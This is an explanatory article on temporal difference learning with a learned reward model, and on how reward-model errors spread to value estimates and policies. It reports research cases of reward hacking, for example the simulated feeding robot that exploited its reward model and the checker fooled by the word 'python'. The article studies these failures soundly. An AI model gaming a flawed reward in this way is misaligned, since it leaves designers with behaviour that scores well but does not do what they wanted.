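# Temporal difference learning on a learned reward: how errors spread and what happens when the reward is refined during training

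## The two estimates inside a temporal difference target

Temporal difference (TD) learning is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. A TD method learns to predict how much reward will follow from a given situation. It makes a prediction, waits one step, makes another, and moves the earlier prediction towards the sum of the later one and the reward received in between.

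The method needs a reward at every step. In a board game, the rules supply one. For many other tasks, nobody can write the reward down as a formula, so developers train a second model to estimate it from how people or, increasingly, other AI models judge the program's behaviour. Each training step then uses two estimates, one of the current reward and one of all the reward still to come.

### States, rewards and values

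In a reinforcement learning problem, an agent and an environment interact in steps. At each step the agent observes a state s, which describes the current situation, and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward r, a single number. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule by which it chooses actions. The policy may be a table or a neural network, and it may be random, with a probability for each action. The standard setting, the Markov decision process, assumes that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Some problems have terminal states, after which the agent receives no more reward. The run from a starting state to a terminal state is an episode.

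What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from some point onward, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 on this step, 0.9 on the next and 0.81 on the one after. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, gives three interpretations of γ. The agent may care more about rewards that come soon, 1 − γ may be the probability that the task ends or changes at each step, or γ may only be a tool for making learning less noisy. Jensen thinks the third interpretation fits best with the practice of evaluating trained agents without a discount.

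The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state when the agent follows a given policy, so it depends on the policy. The value of a terminal state is always 0.

Values in neighbouring states constrain each other. The return from now on is the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state on: G = r₁ + γ(r₂ + γr₃ + …). Taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation,

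V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen in the next step. In words, a state is worth the reward the agent can expect on leaving it, plus the discounted worth of wherever it lands.

### Two targets for the same value

The learner does not know V and has to estimate it from experience. Write V̂ for the estimate. The most direct approach is to play an episode to its end, add up the return G that actually followed each state, and move the estimate part of the way towards it:

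V̂(s) ← V̂(s) + α[G − V̂(s)]

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far. This is the Monte Carlo method, and G is its target. The simplest TD method, TD(0), keeps the same rule and swaps the target:

V̂(s) ← V̂(s) + α[r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)]

The new target, r + γV̂(s′), is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with one observed step in place of the average and the current estimate in place of the true value. The quantity in square brackets is the TD error. Jensen derives the same rule by taking a gradient step on V̂(s) to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, then replacing the expectation with the single transition the agent saw.

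Sutton and Barto explain in the *Temporal-Difference Learning* chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook that the TD target is an estimate for two reasons. It uses one sampled outcome instead of the average in the equation, and V̂ instead of V. The Monte Carlo target is an estimate only because of the sampling. Training an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping.

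The chapter uses a drive home as its example. A motorist leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip. At the car it is raining, and the forecast for the whole trip rises to 40 minutes. A clear highway brings it down to 35, a slow truck puts it back to 40, and the trip takes 43. A Monte Carlo learner can only move these forecasts towards 43 once the motorist is home. A TD learner moves each forecast towards the next one, so the first starts rising from 30 towards 40 while the motorist is still in the car park. If the estimates stay fixed during the episode, the Monte Carlo error at any point equals the discounted sum of the TD errors from there to the end. The two methods differ in when they correct an early forecast and in whether the correction comes directly from the final outcome or through the forecasts in between.

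Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, traces the idea to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which adjusted its evaluation of each position using its evaluation of the next. Sutton named the method, gave its first convergence proofs, and explained why an estimate can be a better target than the actual outcome. Suppose a player knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. The player reaches it from a position they have never seen before and happens to win. A method that learns from outcomes would count the new position as a win, while a TD method would rate it by the record of the position that followed. The TD rating is sounder because the win was luck.

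Sutton tested this on a random walk along a row of seven positions, using 100 training sets of ten walks each. The task was to predict whether a walk would end at the right-hand side. When each method trained repeatedly on the same set until its predictions settled, TD(0) had the lowest error and learning from final outcomes had the highest. With only one pass through each set, a blend of the two targets weighted towards TD did best. TD(0) did worse than the blend because it passes information about an outcome back only one step per presentation.

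As Sutton stated, the board-game argument assumes that the bad position's learned rating is correct. Sutton added that errors in such ratings "will inevitably exist". TD also has no advantage, and may do worse, if the bad position always leads to a win when the player reaches it from the new one. This case breaks the Markov assumption because the outcome then depends on how the player reached the bad position.

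The choice between the full return and the TD target is usually described as a trade between bias and variance. *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning* (van Seijen, Mahmood and colleagues, 2015) explains that the full return is unbiased but typically varies a great deal between episodes, which makes learning slow. The TD target varies much less but is biased, because V̂ is. *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (Greydanus and Olah, 2019) gives a more visual account. Monte Carlo averages over the episodes that happened, while TD in effect averages over every path one could assemble from them by switching episodes wherever they pass through the same state. TD therefore gets more out of the data, but it also passes V̂'s estimate at a shared state back to every state that leads there.

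### A three-state example

A small problem with three states, A, B and C, is enough to illustrate most of what follows. The agent moves from A to B, from B to C, and from C to the end. The reward is 1 for leaving C and 0 for everything else, and the discount factor is 0.9. In B the agent can also choose "stay", which keeps it in B for another step and has a true reward of 0.

Suppose first that the policy is to always move on. All three estimates start at 0 and α = 1, so each update replaces the old estimate with the target. In the first episode, the target is 0 + 0.9 × V̂(B) = 0 when the agent leaves A, and 0 + 0.9 × V̂(C) = 0 when it leaves B. The agent then leaves C and receives a reward of 1. The end state has value 0, so the target is 1 and V̂(C) becomes 1. In the second episode, V̂(A) stays at 0 because V̂(B) is still 0 when the agent leaves A, but V̂(B) then becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.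 In the third, V̂(A) becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

| After episode | V̂(A) | V̂(B) | V̂(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

A fourth episode changes nothing, because every TD error is now 0 and the estimates satisfy the Bellman equation exactly. The effect of the reward at C has spread back one state per episode, as in Sutton's random walk. With a step size of 0.5, the estimates approach the same limits more slowly and are about 0.25, 0.62 and 0.94 after four episodes.

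A Monte Carlo learner with α = 1 would have learned all three values after one episode, since the returns from A, B and C were 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Nothing in this example is random, so TD's lower variance provides no benefit to offset the delay. A TD learner that works through a stored episode backwards, starting from C, also finishes in one pass.

These values are for the policy that always moves on. An agent that stays in B with probability one half at each step would have a value of about 0.82 there instead of 0.9, and about 0.74 in A, because each extra step in B discounts the reward at C further.

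### From predicting to choosing

So far the agent only predicts. To choose between moving on and staying, it helps to have a value for each action. Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. If the policy from then on is the best possible one, the value of the next state is the largest Q available there, and the Bellman equation becomes Q(s,a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′,a′)], where the maximum runs over the actions a′ open to the agent in s′. Sampling one step from it gives the Q-learning update:

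Q̂(s,a) ← Q̂(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q̂(s′,a′) − Q̂(s,a)]

The maximum lets the learner estimate the best policy while behaving differently, for instance by trying actions at random. In the example, Q̂(B, move on) settles at 0.9. Staying once and then moving on is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Moving on immediately is worth 0.09 more, a difference that a modest error in a learned reward could eliminate.

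Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that these estimates converge to the correct optimal values with probability 1 under strict conditions. Rewards must be bounded, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The estimates must be stored in a table with a separate entry for every state and action, which rules out neural networks. The proof also takes the reward as given, with a mean that depends only on the state and action, and does not address whether this is the reward anyone wanted.

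Larger systems often use two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates value, learning from TD targets like the ones above. Training makes the actor more likely to take an action if what followed was better than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it was worse. The critic earns no reward and picks no actions, but its estimates are the baseline for the actor's updates.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

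So far, we have assumed that the reward r is given. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) considered what to do when it is not. For example, the reward for a robot learning to scramble an egg would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write that function. If designers use a rough approximation, the agent tends to learn behaviour that scores well but doesn't satisfy them. But people can usually tell which of two attempts looks better, so Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, asked which they preferred, and fitted a neural network to the answers. That network is the learned reward, r̂(s,a). The true reward r is the score that would express what the designers want, whether or not anyone can compute it.

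The link between rewards and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests. Add up r̂ over every step of a clip and call the totals R̂₁ and R̂₂. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P̂(1 over 2) = exp(R̂₁) / [exp(R̂₁) + exp(R̂₂)]

Equal totals give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts the chance that one beats the other.

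Fitting means choosing the r̂ that makes the recorded answers most probable. The loss for one comparison is −log P̂ of the answer the person gave, and the total loss is the sum over all comparisons. If the model gave clip 1 a 73% chance and the person chose clip 1, the loss is about 0.31. If the person chose clip 2, the loss is about 1.31, and training adjusts r̂ more strongly, lowering the first clip's predicted reward and raising the second's. An answer of "equally good" counts as half an answer for each clip. If the person cannot compare the two clips, the pair is left out of the data. The 2017 system also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people make some mistakes however obvious the choice is.

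The formula uses only differences between total rewards, so it does not fully determine r̂. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes no prediction about clips of equal length, which is why Christiano and colleagues rescaled r̂ to have a mean of zero and a constant spread. Such a constant can still affect a TD learner, because a positive one encourages the agent to prolong an episode where it can. Comparisons also constrain only the total reward over a clip, so many ways of dividing that total among the steps fit the same answer, but a TD update uses the reward of each step individually.

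The reward model and the policy train together, in a loop:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to maximise r̂.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from that behaviour and sends them out for comparison.
3. Supervised learning refits r̂ to all the comparisons so far, and the updated r̂ goes back to step 1.

In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, which took between half an hour and five hours of human time per task. The rewards for the rest came from r̂. Because r̂ changes as the policy learns from it, Christiano and colleagues chose reinforcement learning algorithms that they expected to tolerate a changing reward, including the actor-critic method A2C for Atari games.

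The loop has changed little since, although the judge is now often a model. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, train a simulated robot arm on tasks such as opening a drawer. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, ranks three to five camera frames at a time by how far the task has progressed. They fit r̂ to these rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining item and reduces to Bradley-Terry when there are only two items. The policy then learns by Soft Actor-Critic, whose critic trains on samples from a replay buffer of past experience. Their best version finished with a mean success rate of 86%.

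*Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic, 2026) is even closer to the plain Q-learning above. Its agent sets the lights at a simulated four-way junction and learns with DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. Every 5,000 steps, a language model compares pairs of traffic segments, a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from the answers, and the system recomputes the stored rewards with the new model.

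Some work does not refit the reward model during training. In the offline setting of *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), all the experience is collected beforehand. Developers can then fit the reward model to a set of preferences, use it to label the stored steps, and run an ordinary learning algorithm on them without gathering new behaviour.

### What corrects each estimate

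Put the learned reward where r used to be, and the TD target becomes

r̂(s,a) + γV̂(s′)

Both terms are now outputs of trained models, not observations of what the designers want. This is also true in Q-learning, where the second term is γ max Q̂(s′,a′). A Monte Carlo target would remove V̂ by adding up rewards to the end of the episode, but each of those rewards would still be r̂.

Different evidence corrects each of the two terms. Feedback from outside the loop corrects the learned reward. If r̂ rates a clumsy grasp above a clean one and a judge prefers the clean one, the loss goes up and the next refit moves r̂ toward the judge's ranking. How well this works depends on which clips the judge sees and how good the judge is, but each comparison adds new information.

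In the standard loop, no one checks whether an estimate such as V̂(B) = 0.9 is too high. The critic learns only from later rewards and its own estimates of later states. The last step of an episode is the only one whose target doesn't use the critic's own estimates, because the terminal value is 0 by definition and the target is r̂ alone. In the three-state example, this is the update at C. The estimate at B depends on the one at C, and the estimate at A depends on the one at B, so A is two steps removed from the only nonzero reward.

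Those later rewards also come from r̂. A fully converged critic therefore predicts the return under the learned reward, which matches the return under the true reward only so far as r̂ matches r. TD errors close to zero indicate that V̂ is consistent with r̂ and with itself, but they give no information about whether r̂ is right. If r̂ is 1 for leaving C and 0 elsewhere, the estimates settle at 0.81, 0.9 and 1 and the TD errors reach zero, whether or not the designers wanted the agent to leave C.

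## How an error in the learned reward spreads to earlier states

A critic that has converged gives correct values for r̂. How far those are from the true values depends on the gap between the two rewards at each step,

e(s,a) = r̂(s,a) − r(s,a)

which is positive where the learned reward overrates an action and negative where it underrates one. Critics also make errors of their own, but assume for now that this one has converged exactly, so that e is the only thing wrong.

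### Value errors under a fixed policy

The true value satisfies V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)], and the converged estimate satisfies V̂(s) = E[r̂ + γV̂(s′)]. If the policy is the same in both cases, both averages run over the same actions and next states. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

V̂(s) − V(s) = E[e + γ(V̂(s′) − V(s′))]

This is a Bellman equation again, with e where the reward used to be and the value error where the value used to be. Its solution has the same form as a return:

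V̂(s) − V(s) = E[e₁ + γe₂ + γ²e₃ + …]

Here e₁ is the reward error on the first step from s, e₂ is the error on the next step, and so on. The value error at a state is therefore the expected discounted sum of the reward errors on the steps that follow under the policy.

TD learning carries these errors back to earlier states the same way it carries rewards. Suppose that in the three-state example r̂ is 1.2 for leaving C instead of 1, and the policy always moves on. The critic then overvalues C by 0.2, B by 0.18 and A by 0.162. With α = 1, the error takes three episodes to reach A. An error on leaving A would affect only A, since no state comes before it. Errors of opposite sign can also cancel. If r̂ were also 0.18 too low for leaving B, the values of A and B would both be right, even though two of the three rewards are wrong.

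The effect of a reward error on a policy's estimated values depends on how often the policy receives the incorrect reward. Suppose now that r̂ is 0.2 for staying in B, where the true reward is 0, and correct everywhere else. A policy that always moves on never receives the 0.2, so all its estimated values are correct. A policy that stays with probability one half has estimated values of 1.00 at B and 0.90 at A, while the true values are 0.82 and 0.74. A policy that always stays has an estimated value of 2 at B, where the true value is 0.

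If no single error is larger than ε in either direction, the sum is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, so

|V̂(s) − V(s)| ≤ ε/(1 − γ)

The bound ε/(1 − γ) is 10ε at γ = 0.9 and 100ε at γ = 0.99. The value error reaches this bound only if the learned reward is off by the full ε, in the same direction, on every step forever. For an episode that ends after n steps, the bound is ε(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which is 2.71ε for the three steps from A at γ = 0.9.

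### When the policy follows the learned reward

The point of training on r̂ is to change the policy, and then the errors it meets change as well. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best policy under the learned one. Write J(π) for the true return of a policy from the starting state, and Ĵ(π) for its return under r̂. What the designers lose by training on r̂ is J(π*) − J(π̂), which the literature calls regret or suboptimality. Adding and subtracting the same terms splits it into three parts:

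J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ is the best policy under r̂. By the identity above, the last bracket is the expected discounted sum of e along the path of π̂, and the first is minus the same sum along the path of π*. So the loss is at most the overrating where the new policy goes plus the underrating where the best policy would have gone. Each of these is at most ε/(1 − γ), which gives

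J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

The factor of 2 cannot be reduced. For example, suppose an agent must choose between two loops, one with a true reward of 2ε per step and the other with 0. If r̂ underestimates the first by ε and overestimates the second by ε, both have a learned reward of ε per step. An agent that then chooses the second loop loses 2ε on every step.

*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) proves a version of this bound for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The paper studies programs that infer a reward from an expert's behaviour, but the lemma holds for any two reward functions. The bound multiplies the reward error at each state and action by the difference between how often π* and π̂ go there, so an error adds nothing where both policies go equally often. In the example, every policy leaves A exactly once, so an error in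 the reward for leaving A makes the value of A wrong but does not make the resulting policy worse. Lindner and colleagues also point out that an error in a state that is hard to reach does little harm to the resulting policy.

### The error on staying, worked through

In the earlier case where r̂ is 0.2 for staying in B, staying forever is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 under r̂, while moving on is worth 0.9. The agent therefore stays, and its true return is 0.

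A Q-learner can come to prefer staying in B after trying it once. Suppose it has already learned that moving on from B is worth 0.9. With α = 1, the first stay sets Q̂(B, stay) to 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.01, which is higher than 0.9. The target for the next stay includes this raised estimate, so Q̂(B, stay) rises to about 1.11, then 1.20, and on towards 2. At that limit, the bootstrapped term contributes 1.8 and the reward for the step contributes 0.2.

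The choice changes from moving on to staying when the error e exceeds 0.09, which is how much more moving on at once is worth than staying for one step first. Staying forever is worth 10e, which exceeds 0.9 at the same threshold.

| Error on staying | Apparent worth of staying forever | Choice in B | V̂(A) | True return from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | move on | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | move on | 0.81 | 0.81 |
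| 0.10 | 1.0 | stay | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 2.0 | stay | 1.80 | 0 |

The loss is zero for errors up to 0.09, then jumps to everything the agent could have earned. At e = 0.2 the loss from B is 0.9, well below the bound of 2ε/(1 − γ) = 4. The learned reward overrates the new policy's path by 2 and does not underrate the best policy's path, which lowers the bound to 2. The remaining difference between the bound and the loss comes from the middle bracket, which is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1.

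The estimated value of A is also wrong, even though r̂ is correct there, so an error in r̂ at a later state can cause a bad decision at A. If A had a second exit with a true reward of 1.5, an agent that compared this reward with V̂(A) = 1.80 would reject that exit, go to B and earn nothing.

Adding a constant to the reward can cause the same flip, and comparing equal-length clips cannot reveal that constant. If r̂ is too high by c on every step, staying forever looks worth 10c, and moving on looks worth 0.9 + 1.9c because the episode ends two steps later. The agent stays for any c above about 0.11.

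### Noise averages out and bias does not

So far e has been a fixed number for each state and action. The error can also change from visit to visit, as when a sensor reads too high on one visit and too low on the next. Errors that are independent and average to zero, called noise, leave the expected TD target unchanged and only make individual updates vary more. A systematic error, or bias, keeps its sign whenever the same situation comes up.

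When rewards are noisy, a learned reward can work better than the observed one. In *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018) gave agents corrupted rewards, trained a second network to predict those rewards from the state, and used the prediction in the TD target in place of the reward just received. With a table, averaging N independent samples of a reward divides its variance by N, so if single rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average of 100 has a standard deviation of 0.04. This reduces the variance of the target, provided that the reward and the next state's value do not tend to move in opposite directions.

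In their main tests, they trained four simulated robots with PPO, a common policy-training algorithm, using ten runs for each robot. They compared the method with plain PPO and with a version that predicted rewards only as a side task, and measured its gain over the better of the two. With no added noise, the estimated reward did about 8% worse on average. With Gaussian noise, it did better on all four robots, by an average of 29% at the lowest noise level and 176% at the highest. When they replaced 40% of the rewards with random numbers between −1 and 1, the average gain was 557%.

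That last figure can mislead, because each percentage is a gain divided by the baseline's lead over a random policy, which shrinks as noise lowers the baseline's score, and because one robot with a gain of 2,044% accounts for most of the average. Raw scores are easier to interpret. In the Atari game Breakout under the heaviest Gaussian noise, the better baseline scored 10.9 and the agent with the estimated reward scored 209.7, not far below the 250 to 275 that all versions reached without noise. Randomly replacing rewards with zero was a harder case. On the robots, the method gave little or no average gain until 90% of the rewards were missing.

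In all three kinds of corruption, the average observed reward is the true reward r times a positive constant, which limits what the experiments show. Zero-mean Gaussian noise leaves the average at r, while replacing a fraction of rewards with zero, or with random numbers that average zero, shrinks it to a fixed fraction of r. A learner that averages well therefore ends up with a reward that ranks policies correctly. A systematic error does not average out. If every observed reward for staying in B is 0 + 0.2 + noise, the average tends to 0.2 as data accumulates, and the agent becomes more certain of the wrong value.

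A learned reward can turn noise into bias. When a few mistaken answers from a judge push r̂ too high for some action, the fitted network gives the same inflated reward on every visit. The critic can't reduce this error by averaging over more visits, because each one repeats it, so only new labels would help. Romoff and colleagues' estimator received a fresh sample of the reward at each step, but an agent that learns from human comparisons does not.

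Work on language models has tested the same distinction at a larger scale. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer the model writes, for instance against an answer key, and the result is the reward. The usual training algorithm has no critic and compares each answer with others to the same question, so reward errors reach the policy directly rather than through TD targets. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that their structure matters more than their rate.

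If a checker makes random errors, accepting a fraction a of wrong answers and rejecting a fraction b of right ones, the average reward is a for a wrong answer and 1 − b for a right one, a gap of J = 1 − a − b. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, right answers still earn 0.7 more than wrong ones on average, so the policy learns in the right direction but with a weaker signal. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses J to measure how much better a checker is than random guessing.

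Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems and sometimes inverted every test result for a whole group of answers. At inversion rates up to 20%, the final score stayed within one point of clean training, although the confidence interval at 20% allows a loss of nearly three points. They chose the errors anew each time a problem came up, and note that this does not model a checker that keeps making the same mistakes. When they replaced the tests with a small language model as judge, the best score fell from 0.90 to 0.70, but this was a single run, and the judge's errors differed from the inverted test results in number and kind.

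By contrast, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the answer key rose, with measurable harm even at 20–30%. An error in the key stays the same each time the question is repeated, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Gupta and Joshi add that the model itself had produced these wrong answers, so training rewarded mistakes it was already inclined to make. The effect also depends on the model. In another study they cover, inverting the rewards for 40% of questions lowered one model's score by about four points, while a different model collapsed at 30%.

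In a controlled experiment on arithmetic problems, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". This lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to use it.

The direction of the error also matters. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) held the total reward error constant in an arithmetic task and found that models ended up worse when more of that error was overrating. Overrating a wrong answer pushes the policy towards it, while underrating a correct answer weakens the push towards the correct one. The loss bound treats both kinds of error the same, but it limits only the final damage and does not describe the course of training.

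### Why a low average error is not enough

Both bounds use ε, the largest error in r̂ anywhere. Developers cannot measure ε. They can measure r̂'s average error on test data, but this can be small even when the error is large in rare cases.

If the average size of the error over the data is δ, the error on a state and action that make up a share p of the data can be as large as δ/p. If every state and action has a share of at least p, no error exceeds δ/p and the loss is at most 2δ/[p(1 − γ)]. A low enough average error therefore guarantees a good policy for any given data set that includes every state and action, but no fixed value of δ is low enough for all such data sets. If staying in B makes up only 1% of the steps in the data, an error of 0.2 on staying adds 0.002 to the average, and the agent still stays forever. If it makes up 0.1%, the same error adds 0.0002.

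Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a result of this type for rewards fitted to comparisons. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model. Measured along the feature differences that the comparisons cover, the fitted reward then converges to the true one as the number of comparisons n grows. But they also construct a problem with four actions, and a way of sampling comparisons, for which choosing the action with the highest fitted reward gives an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every n greater than 1.

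The failure comes from picking the option with the highest estimate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the simplest case, a choice among options with unknown average rewards. An option with very few samples can look best by luck, and the agent then chooses it over a good option for which it has plenty of data. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) bounds the loss from such a choice by the largest estimation error among the available actions, but the bound is uninformative when the data lack the coverage it requires.

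One remedy is pessimism, which ranks options by a cautious lower estimate of their reward. If the lower estimate never exceeds the true reward, no option is overrated, and the loss bound depends only on how much the estimate underrates rewards along the best policy's path. In Zhu and colleagues' four-action problem, a pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with high probability. This guarantee requires data only about what a good policy would do.

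### Accurate reward models that trained bad policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, looked for this failure in simulated robots. They used each task's known true reward to label pairs of trajectories, so the preferences in the main experiment contained no human mistakes. The trajectories came from an expert policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in. They fitted a reward model to 52,326 comparisons, trained one policy on it and another on the true reward, and scored both policies under both rewards.

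| Task | Test accuracy of r̂ | Success, trained on r̂ | Success, trained on r | Return under r̂: trained on r̂ / on r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 / 3.4 |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 / 124.0 |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 / 10.3 |

The last column shows that the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one in all three tasks. The bad policies had therefore succeeded at what r̂ measured, so poor training does not explain why they were bad.

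In nearly all of the feeding robot's training trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model fitted the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. The two agree in front of the face, but past the mouth the signed distance keeps falling, so r̂ keeps rising as the spoon moves behind the patient's head. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun far faster than in any of the data, because fast rotation in the data was slightly correlated with high reward. Test accuracy reflects e only on the paths in the data, but the overrating term in the loss bound depends on e along the new policy's path.

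A reward model that fits its training data better can be less accurate on the states that the trained policy visits. Tien and colleagues found that a larger network's reward was closer to the true reward than a smaller one's on states in the training data (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on states the trained policy visited (0.707 against 0.598). Similarly, when they added simulated judging errors to the labels, test accuracy stayed high but the policies got much worse.

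More comparisons helped in some tasks. Success at feeding rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with the full set, while itch-scratching stayed near zero at every size. Removing inputs that were irrelevant to the true reward made a large difference for the reaching robot. The exception was a simulated running robot, for which the two larger datasets gave a learned reward that roughly agreed with the true one. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the model's inputs, so there was little room for a misleading substitute. The results come from small networks on simulated tasks, and they describe a reward model that is not trained on its policy's behavior, because all the comparisons were collected before the policy trained.

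Language models show a milder version of the pattern. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a reward model's test accuracy helps predict the regret of the policy trained on it, but that models of similar accuracy can produce policies with quite different regret. The link was weaker when PPO trained the policy than when the reward model only picked the best of several finished answers. PPO moves the policy further from its starting point, and so further from the data used to measure accuracy.

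### Rewards for states that cannot occur

When an agent plans with a learned model of the environment, r̂ has to score states generated by the model. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) bounds the value error in this setting for deterministic environments and action sequences chosen without looking at the state. The first bound is the sum of two terms. One is the expected discounted size of the reward error on the real states that the actions lead to, which is the fixed-policy result from above with absolute values. The other measures how often the model predicts the wrong state, and it is zero if the model is exact.

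This bound is too harsh, since a wrongly predicted state does no harm if its reward is right. Talvitie's second bound imagines the same actions running in the environment and in the model side by side:

value error ≤ E[ |r(s₁,a₁) − r̂(z₁,a₁)| + γ|r(s₂,a₂) − r̂(z₂,a₂)| + … ]

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the real states and z₁, z₂ the model's. The model's states can be wrong as long as the rewards match step by step. To get from value error to the loss of the resulting plan, a further result multiplies by 4/(1 − γ), which is 40 at γ = 0.9, and adds a term for the planner's own limitations.

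Talvitie tested this in a simple video game in which a ship fires at targets and an explosion on the screen marks each hit. The dynamics model predicted each pixel from a neighbourhood too small to get the explosions right. A hand-written reward function that checked for the correct explosion was accurate on every real screen. But the model's screens seldom contained a correct explosion, so the planner received no reward for hitting a target and played badly. Talvitie also trained a reward function on the model's flawed screens, pairing each with the reward from the matching moment in the real game. When the dynamics model had also trained on its own predictions, planning with this reward function worked about as well as planning with a perfect model.

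## When the learned reward already counts the future

So far the reward error e could take any form. When r̂ is learned from human judgement, it is especially likely to be too high wherever the agent is about to do well. A TD learner adds up rewards over time, so it can count the same expected success again at every step that leads towards it.

### Reward mixed with value

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call this conflation. A learned reward conflates reward and value if

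c r̂(s) + k = (1 − β) r(s) + β V*(s)

for some positive number c, some constant k and some β above 0 and no greater than 1. V* is the value under the best policy, and β is the degree of conflation. The formula includes c and k because, in a task that never ends, rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it does not change which policies are better.

With c = 1 and k = 0, the formula gives a reward error of e = β(V* − r). This error is largest in states that are means to an end, which give little reward themselves but lead to high reward later. It is also a bias in the sense used earlier.

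In the A-B-C example, the true values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. At β = 0.2, either action in B has a learned reward of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and leaving C still gives a reward of 1. Moving on from B is then worth 0.18 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.08, while staying forever is worth 0.18/(1 − 0.9) = 1.8, so the agent stays and its true return is 0. The same happens for any β above 1/9. The reward at C raises r̂ at B, and the critic adds up that raised reward over every step in B, even though the agent never goes on to C.

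### Why comparisons of short clips produce it

In an example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that sees only the choice cannot tell which, but the two cases call for different help.

The same ambiguity affects clips. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a robot on a grid that earns 1 in the top right corner and 0 everywhere else. Two clips that end before the robot gets there have equal total rewards, so the standard Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will choose between them at random. But real people will tend to prefer the clip in which the robot moves towards the corner. A model that adds up rewards can fit those answers only by giving higher rewards to squares nearer the corner.

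Marklund and colleagues prove how far this can go. Suppose that judges score a clip by the true rewards in it plus V* of the state where it ends. Take two clips of a single move each, both starting in s₀, one ending in s₁ and the other in s₁′. The difference between the judge's scores is

[r(s₀) + V*(s₁)] − [r(s₀) + V*(s₁′)] = V*(s₁) − V*(s₁′)

Under the standard model, the same answers depend on r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′), because r̂(s₀) cancels too. Fitting makes this difference equal to V*(s₁) − V*(s₁′). If chains of such comparisons connect all the states, r̂ equals V* plus a constant, which is conflation of degree 1.

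The theorem assumes unlimited data and judges who know the values exactly, so more comparisons or better-informed judges would not remove the problem. The mistake is in the model of how people choose. With longer clips, the fitted reward is a mixture of reward and value.

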